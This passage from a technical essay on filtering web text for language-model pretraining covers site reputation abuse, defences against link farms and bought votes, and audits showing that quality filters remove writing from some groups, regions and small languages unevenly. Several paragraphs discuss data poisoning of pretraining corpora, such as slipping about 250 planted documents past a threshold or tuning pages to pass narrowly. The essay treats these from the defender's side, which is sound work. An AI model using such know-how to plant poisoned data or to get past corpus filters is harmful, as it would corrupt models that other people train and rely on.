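Site reputation abuse occurs when a third party publishes on an established site to benefit from that site's ranking, for example in a coupon section rented from a newspaper. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that moving such content to another established site may break the rule again, but moving it to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to be a problem. The content may be the same in both cases, but on the new domain it doesn't benefit from a reputation that others earned.

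Host-level scores in a corpus pipeline give every page this kind of unearned benefit. Builders can reduce it by scoring the sections of large sites separately and giving a new section an average score until it has a record of its own. Smaller sections have fewer votes and links, so their scores will be less certain.

### How pretraining differs from search

Search engines can correct their mistakes while people are still using the results. Google can remove a single page quickly once it finds a problem, although broad changes take longer. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) reported that the March 2024 spam update could take up to two weeks, and Google expected the accompanying core update to take up to a month. A site's owner can also appeal a penalty imposed by a Google employee.

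A trained model keeps what it learned from a bad page until somebody replaces the model or trains it further, and Souly and colleagues found that further training works slowly. The builder can remove the page from the next corpus, but that doesn't change models already in use.

Search engines also get feedback on individual pages from what visitors do after clicking. When a language model gives a bad answer, it is much harder to find out which of billions of documents contributed to it, so a corpus builder may never learn that the filter failed.

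People who try to influence pretraining also get little feedback, except that they can download an open corpus and look for their own pages. Builders of open corpora could keep the exact thresholds private until training ends, then publish them so others can reproduce the work. This would hide the thresholds from attackers during one training run, but attackers could still study them before the next.

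Corpus builders don't have to rank new pages immediately, as search engines do, so they can also use hindsight, such as by applying this year's blocklists to pages from two years ago. Waiting a few months before using a new crawl would expose some short campaigns, such as those that buy GitHub stars, but the training data would cover less about recent events.

Votes and links from before a filter became known are safer than later ones, because nobody had a reason to fake them for that filter. Some are still fake, though, because spammers were already building link farms for search engines by the early 2000s, and companies have other reasons to buy votes. Older votes and links also can't be used to judge pages published since.

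Unlike a corpus builder, a search engine also has to put one page first, and a spam page in that position can mislead everyone who searches for the subject. A corpus contains billions of pages, so its builder doesn't need to rank the best two correctly. The builder can sort pages into a few broad tiers, limit the weight of any one site, and accept mistakes that would be more serious at the top of a results page.

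But this flexibility helps attackers too, since they don't need the top position either. For an attack like the one in the poisoning experiments, getting 250 documents past the threshold could be enough. Broad tiers and low thresholds are reasonable for reducing ordinary spam, but they offer little protection against a small, targeted attack. Defending against one requires limits on individual sources and tests of the finished model.

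### Defences and their costs

These defences address different attacks, so a builder can combine them. Nobody has measured how much each would help in a pretraining pipeline.

| Defence | Attack it hinders | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count linking domains instead of pages or hosts | Farms built on free pages and host names | Little computing; treats independent blogs on one platform as a single site |
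| Let trust start only from checked seeds | Isolated farms and copied sites | Weeks of expert checking; unlinked sites get no trust |
| Use separate seeds for each language and subject | Capture of a few important seeds; also reduces bias | More reviewers and more scores to maintain |
| Limit the text taken from each site | Flooding from one trusted site | Loses good text from large archives unless they are exempt |
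| Reset a site's reputation when its owner changes | Expired domains | Comparing old crawls; some redesigned sites lose their reputation |
| Score sections of large sites separately | Rented sections | Less evidence for each score |
| Subtract suspicious votes and links instead of deleting the page | Fake votes bought to remove a rival's page | Some pages that bought votes stay in |
| Use signals from before the filter became known | Votes and links bought to pass the filter | No evidence about new pages |
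| Keep thresholds private until training ends | Pages tuned to pass narrowly | Outsiders can't check the filter until later |
| Wait before using new pages, then apply current blocklists | Short campaigns | Less recent knowledge |
| Keep sampling weights low | A few planted pages repeated many times | Smaller gain from good pages |

A builder with little money could start by counting domains, limiting the text from each site and keeping weights low, because these steps need no reviewers and little new data. Trusted seeds are worth the extra work mainly if links or votes decide which pages enter the corpus. If the signal only adjusts weights slightly, an attacker gains less by faking it, and the weeks needed to check seeds may be better spent checking the sites that supply the most text.

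## Finding out whose writing the filter removes, and limiting the loss

A filter that requires readers also excludes honest writers with few readers, such as those who write in small languages or about places that few outsiders look up. Builders can measure this loss by auditing the filter: they compare how often it keeps documents from different groups, then test what a model trained on the filtered text fails to learn. Published audits have found uneven losses, but they mostly examined content classifiers and word lists, not filters that use actual votes or visits.

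### Running an audit

An audit needs the documents from before filtering. As Ostendorff notes, published corpora usually leave out the rejected pages, so outsiders have to rebuild the original pool from the crawl. The audit then has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the unfiltered pool, large enough to include several hundred documents from the smallest group of interest.
2. Label each document by language, region, topic and, where the site provides it, the kind of author.
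3. Run the filter and calculate each group's survival rate, which is the share of its documents that the filter keeps.
4. Compare groups again within the same topic and length. A region may lose many pages because it has many online shops.
5. Read some of the removed documents from each group, since they may deserve removal.
6. Train one model on the filtered text and another on a random selection of the same size, then compare them on rare facts and on each language.

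The blocklist for C4, a widely used corpus of cleaned web text, shows what the third and fifth steps can reveal. C4's builders removed every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched C4 for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. An automatic classifier found 447,032 such documents before the blocklist was applied and 280,604 after. That means 63 percent survived, compared with about 92 percent of all documents, so the blocklist removed documents classified as African American Language at almost five times the overall rate.

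Three native speakers of African American Language found recognisable features of it in less than half of the documents they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The blocklist also removed many texts that the annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped. Some of the removed documents were therefore no loss to speakers of the language, but the survival rate alone can't show how many.

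Wrong labels usually hide a difference between groups instead of creating one. Suppose a filter keeps 20 percent of one group's pages and 40 percent of another's. If a tenth of the pages under each label belong to the other group, the audit will measure 22 and 38 percent. In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

where *e* is the share of wrong labels in each group. This holds only if the errors have nothing to do with the filter's decisions.

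Small losses also compound over a pipeline. If a group's writing survives each of five steps at a rate 10 percent below average, the group ends up with 59 percent of its original share. Builders should audit the whole pipeline as well as each filter.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In the best-known audit of this kind, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles in school newspapers are fairly similar in type, and each can be linked to census data through its school's location.

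The researchers then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, on the average scores of 968 schools. The scores here run from 0 to 100:

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
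| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they tend to occur together. The regression predicts that articles from a school in an entirely urban county, where half the adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score 12 points higher than those from a school in an entirely rural county, where 15 percent have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, raising an article's score from 30 to 42 would roughly double its chance of entering the corpus, from 0.8 to 1.6 percent.

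These factors explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Among opinion pieces, the subject mattered more, with articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than those about food. The regression on schools did not control for subject, so some of wealthy urban schools' advantage may come from what their students choose to write about.

The filter's scores were also only weakly related to other standards of quality. Articles from news outlets with good and bad records on factual accuracy scored about the same. Scores for 12,100 essays from an English-language exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and depended far more on the essay question. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. The failure to separate reliable news outlets from unreliable ones is a more serious weakness than the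 disagreement with prize juries, whose judgments a pretraining filter doesn't have to match.

#### How few sites supply most of the text

Gururangan and colleagues also counted the sources of OpenWebText, the open copy of WebText. The top 1 percent of its 311,000 domains supplied 75 percent of the documents, on average about 300 times as many per domain as the rest. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, about 115,000 documents each, and most of the other leading sources were also large British and American news organisations.

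Some of this concentration is natural, because the BBC publishes far more than a village website does. To find out how much Reddit's votes added to it, an auditor would have to compare these shares with the same domains' shares of an unfiltered crawl. But limiting how much each site can contribute would reduce the concentration whatever its cause, and it also helps against spam.

### Survival by occupation and region

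*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 10.3 million websites by using their "about" pages, where site owners describe themselves. The team extracted topics, occupations and countries from these pages, then ran ten filters on another page from each site.

The team rebuilt several content classifiers and looked at the pages with the highest and lowest tenth of scores. If a classifier ignored occupation, about 10 percent of each occupation's pages would fall in each tenth. The actual shares were very different:

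| Positive examples for the classifier | Share of pages in the top tenth | Share of pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, craftspeople 24% |
| A mix like GPT-3's | News correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |

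The classifiers apparently learned which subjects Reddit users and Wikipedia editors like to link to. Topic affected most scores more than region or the kind of author did. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher. Pages by individuals also scored higher than pages by organisations, which the team had not expected.

Region mattered most when software checked whether a page was in English, and pages removed at this step never reach a readership filter, even if they have many readers. One common language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove sites from East Asia as sites from Northern Europe. Some detectors mistook foreign names for another language, and some pages did mix English with Chinese or another local language. Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. The true losses are probably larger, because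 the study included only pages that another detector had already classified as likely English.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares how often four filters for hateful or sexual content flag English sentences from Common Crawl that mention different groups of people. The word list used for C4 flagged 77 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people, 49 percent of those mentioning people who are not transgender, and 99 percent of those mentioning Central Americans.

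The comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these are not removal rates for all such sentences. A group could have a high rate for the word list because the other three filters rarely flag it. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences they judged, but the team had deliberately chosen many on which the automatic systems disagreed. The study gives good reason to check these word lists, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much text they remove.

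### Small languages and regions

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to audit corpora in many languages, though its region labels are rough. It uses web addresses to assign regions to documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, two open collections that together contain 30.9 billion documents, but this worked for only 26 percent of them. Even the highest-confidence labels matched the country declared in the page's code just 41 percent of the time, partly because a site's address, server and audience can belong to different countries.

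The full collection has 1.33 billion English documents associated with the United Kingdom but only 546 Chichewa documents associated with Malawi. A random sample can easily miss a community this small. In an earlier version of the analysis, which used only about a fiftieth of the English text, the Caribbean appeared to lack documents on cultural topics. The gap disappeared when the team used the full collection.

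A large number of documents doesn't guarantee variety either. In about a third of the language-region combinations that the team studied in detail, more than half of the documents came from one domain. In 83 of these, all the documents did, and the domain was typically a multilingual portal or a content farm filled with machine translations. Auditors who counted only documents would mistake such a farm for good coverage of the language.

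The crawl also limits what an audit can find. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that Common Crawl's statistics describe the pages it collected, not the wider web. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, warns that Common Crawl probably underrepresents languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya, relative to their presence online. Common Crawl prioritizes well-linked hosts, which may contribute to this, since doing so reduced the variety of top-level domains in Ostendorff's simulations.

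*Infini-News* (2026), which indexes 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, plots five small languages whose monthly volumes are four to six orders of magnitude below those of the largest. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in such a language, and in others none. Filtering out a single host can therefore leave the corpus with no news in that language.

### What happens to rare knowledge

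*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term long-tail knowledge for information that appears rarely in training text, including niche expertise, small languages and local history. A filter endangers this knowledge more than common facts because there are fewer copies to lose. If a filter keeps each document with probability *s*, the chance that at least one of *k* documents stating a fact survives is

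$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

A filter that keeps a tenth of all documents will almost certainly keep a fact that appears in 100 of them. A fact that appears in 10 documents has a 65 percent chance of being kept, and a fact that appears in only one has a 10 percent chance. If the filter keeps only 5 percent of a particular group's documents, a fact that appears in 10 of them has a 40 percent chance. The losses are less predictable if all the documents containing a fact are on the same host, because a host-level filter will keep or remove them together.

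Even if a document survives the filter, the model may not learn the facts in it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. The models did better on topics with more published work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

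For 16 models of known size, the team fitted the curve

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The estimate for β was 0.46. If a model scores 0.50 on a topic, a tenfold reduction in *S* would therefore lower its score to 0.39. That gives a rough idea of the harm from a filter that removes nine tenths of the text on a topic. It is only rough because Smith and colleagues did not change anyone's training data, and the number of published works is an imperfect substitute for the number of documents a model has read.

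In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted how often each fact appeared in the corpus used to train the models they tested. Models of different designs and sizes performed similarly on common facts but differed clearly on rare ones. An audit that reports only an average score can therefore miss weaker performance on rare facts. It should group questions by how many documents in the unfiltered pool contain the answer and report a score for each group.

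Questions can also come from the text that a filter rejects. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, searched documents that the *DataComp-LM* classifier scored low for pairs that disagreed about a fact, and turned these into 1,094 questions. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both versions on 52 percent of the questions and gave neither correctly on only 2 percent. Models were more likely to give both when more documents in the team's web corpus supported the less common version.

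This doesn't mean that filtering removes little knowledge, because the team kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers. Models could therefore have learned both from pages that passed the filter. Some of the answers may also be errors, which a builder might want to remove. One question is about Mother Teresa's birthday, which most sources put on August 26 and some on August 27. A test of what knowledge a filter removes would need facts that appear only in the removed pages and are confirmed by people who know the subject.

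### The price of keeping unread pages

Protecting pages with few readers would preserve local history, but also a lot of spam, empty templates and machine-written text. In Mohri and colleagues' sample of Common Crawl, only 45 percent of the text passed a standard filter for excessive repetition. The complete *DataComp-LM* pipeline kept 2.1 percent, so a single pass over the raw text would take about 48 times as much computation as a pass over the filtered text.

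Mohri and colleagues also tested the effect of junk directly by adding random strings or documents with their words shuffled to the training data. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, predicted ordinary text worse after training on either. Larger models nearly closed the gap with enough training, and a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of the shuffled sets than without them. A developer with enormous computing power can therefore keep far more of the web than a small team can.

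The paper's measurements covered English text, so they don't show whether junk interferes with learning small languages or rare facts. The paper cites earlier work with artificial data in which junk greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store. If real web junk has the same effect, keeping every unread page could crowd out the rare facts the builder wanted to protect.

The gains from obscure hosts in link-based experiments were also modest. It makes more sense to remove clear spam first, then decide how to treat the remaining pages with few readers.

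### Remedies compared on two languages

Suppose 20 million users of a social platform read one language and 500,000 read another. The first language has a million pages and the second has 100,000. In both, 10 percent of pages are excellent, 20 percent are good and 70 percent are poor. For every million users who read the language, an excellent page gets an average of 10 votes, a good page gets 2 and a poor page gets 0.2.

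An excellent page therefore gets about 200 votes in the larger language but only 5 in the smaller one, and a good page gets about 40 and 1. The calculations assume that counts vary around these averages according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A threshold of 3 votes, the same as WebText's, would keep 83 percent of pages in the larger language, including most of the poor ones, but only 10 percent in the smaller.

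If the corpus has room for 110,000 pages, different rules divide the space as follows. The row for speakers assumes 100 million people speak the larger language and 10 million speak the smaller.

| Rule | Pages in the larger language | Pages in the smaller language | Excellent pages in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes overall | 110,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Top tenth of each language | 100,000 | 10,000 | 108,600 |
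| Most votes per million platform users | 100,000 | 10,000 | 108,600 |
| Most votes per million speakers | 106,100 | 3,900 | 103,800 |
| 20,000 places reserved for the smaller language | 90,000 | 20,000 | 99,700 |

#### Ranking within each language

Ranking by total votes excludes every page in the smaller language, even though 10,000 of them are excellent, and selects merely good pages from the larger language instead. Ranking within each language corrects this and improves the whole corpus. Selection is less accurate in the smaller language, where about 14 percent of the chosen pages are only good and got a few extra votes by luck.

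Ranking within groups may improve link-based signals too. Ostendorff found that PageRank correlated positively with classifier scores among hosts with the same top-level domain. Combining hosts from different top-level domains can hide this correlation.

Keeping the same share of each language would be a mistake if most pages in one language came from a machine-translated content farm. Reading a few hundred pages from each language would let the builder set a separate rate for each.

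Ranking by votes also requires enough voters. On X, a Community Note, which adds context to a post, needs ratings from people with different political views before it appears. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) warns that small languages may have too few raters for this. In the example, an excellent page in a language with only 50,000 users would get half a vote on average, and 61 percent of such pages would get none, so no ranking by votes could find them.

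A content classifier can help in such cases. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* found that a classifier trained only on English still improved models for 20 other languages. To keep large languages from dominating a shared classifier, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) draws 100,000 positive examples per language and, where a language has too few, repeats them at most three times.

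#### Adjusting for the size of the community

In this example, dividing votes by the number of platform users gives the same result as ranking within languages. It is also more flexible, because it can take fewer pages from a language with less good text. But it requires the number of people who could have voted, and public statistics usually give the number of speakers. Here, a fifth of the larger language's speakers use the platform, compared with a twentieth of the smaller language's, so dividing by speakers makes the smaller language's pages look less popular than they are, and that language loses more than 6,000 places.

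The number of accounts that voted on anything in the language that month would be a better measure. The builder should also shrink the rates for very small audiences, as for pages with few views.

#### Minimum quotas

A quota guarantees a language or topic space even if its readership data are poor, but it works badly if the builder sets it too high. Compared with ranking within languages, reserving 20,000 places for the smaller language, twice its number of excellent pages, adds only about 1,150 excellent pages in that language and removes 10,000 in the larger one. The corpus ends up with slightly fewer excellent pages in total than under the ranking by total votes.

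Quotas can also force a builder to repeat text. A language with 100 million tokens can fill a quota of a billion only if training repeats the same text ten times, and repeated text is worth much less than new text. Limiting the number of repeats and leaving the rest of the quota unused would be safer.

Any rule that helps small communities also makes manipulation easier. In the example, four bought votes would get a page into the top tenth in the smaller language, compared with more than a hundred in the larger one. Limits on how much text each site can contribute are therefore especially important in small languages.

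#### Sources chosen by the community

For the smallest languages, the most practical approach may be to ask speakers which sites, newspapers and archives are worth including. This doesn't depend on votes or links, and speakers can identify machine translations that an outsider would miss. Official lists often understate how much there is to find. *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) searched research papers for language datasets and found 609, in 53 languages that were missing or nearly invisible in the main catalogues.

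Nominations take time, and the people who answer may favour formal writing or their own region's dialect. Using several nominators from different places would reduce this bias. Nominators can also tell a builder which sources to leave out. As Lucy and colleagues point out, some people would prefer that nobody used their writing to train a model, and a low survival rate doesn't harm them.
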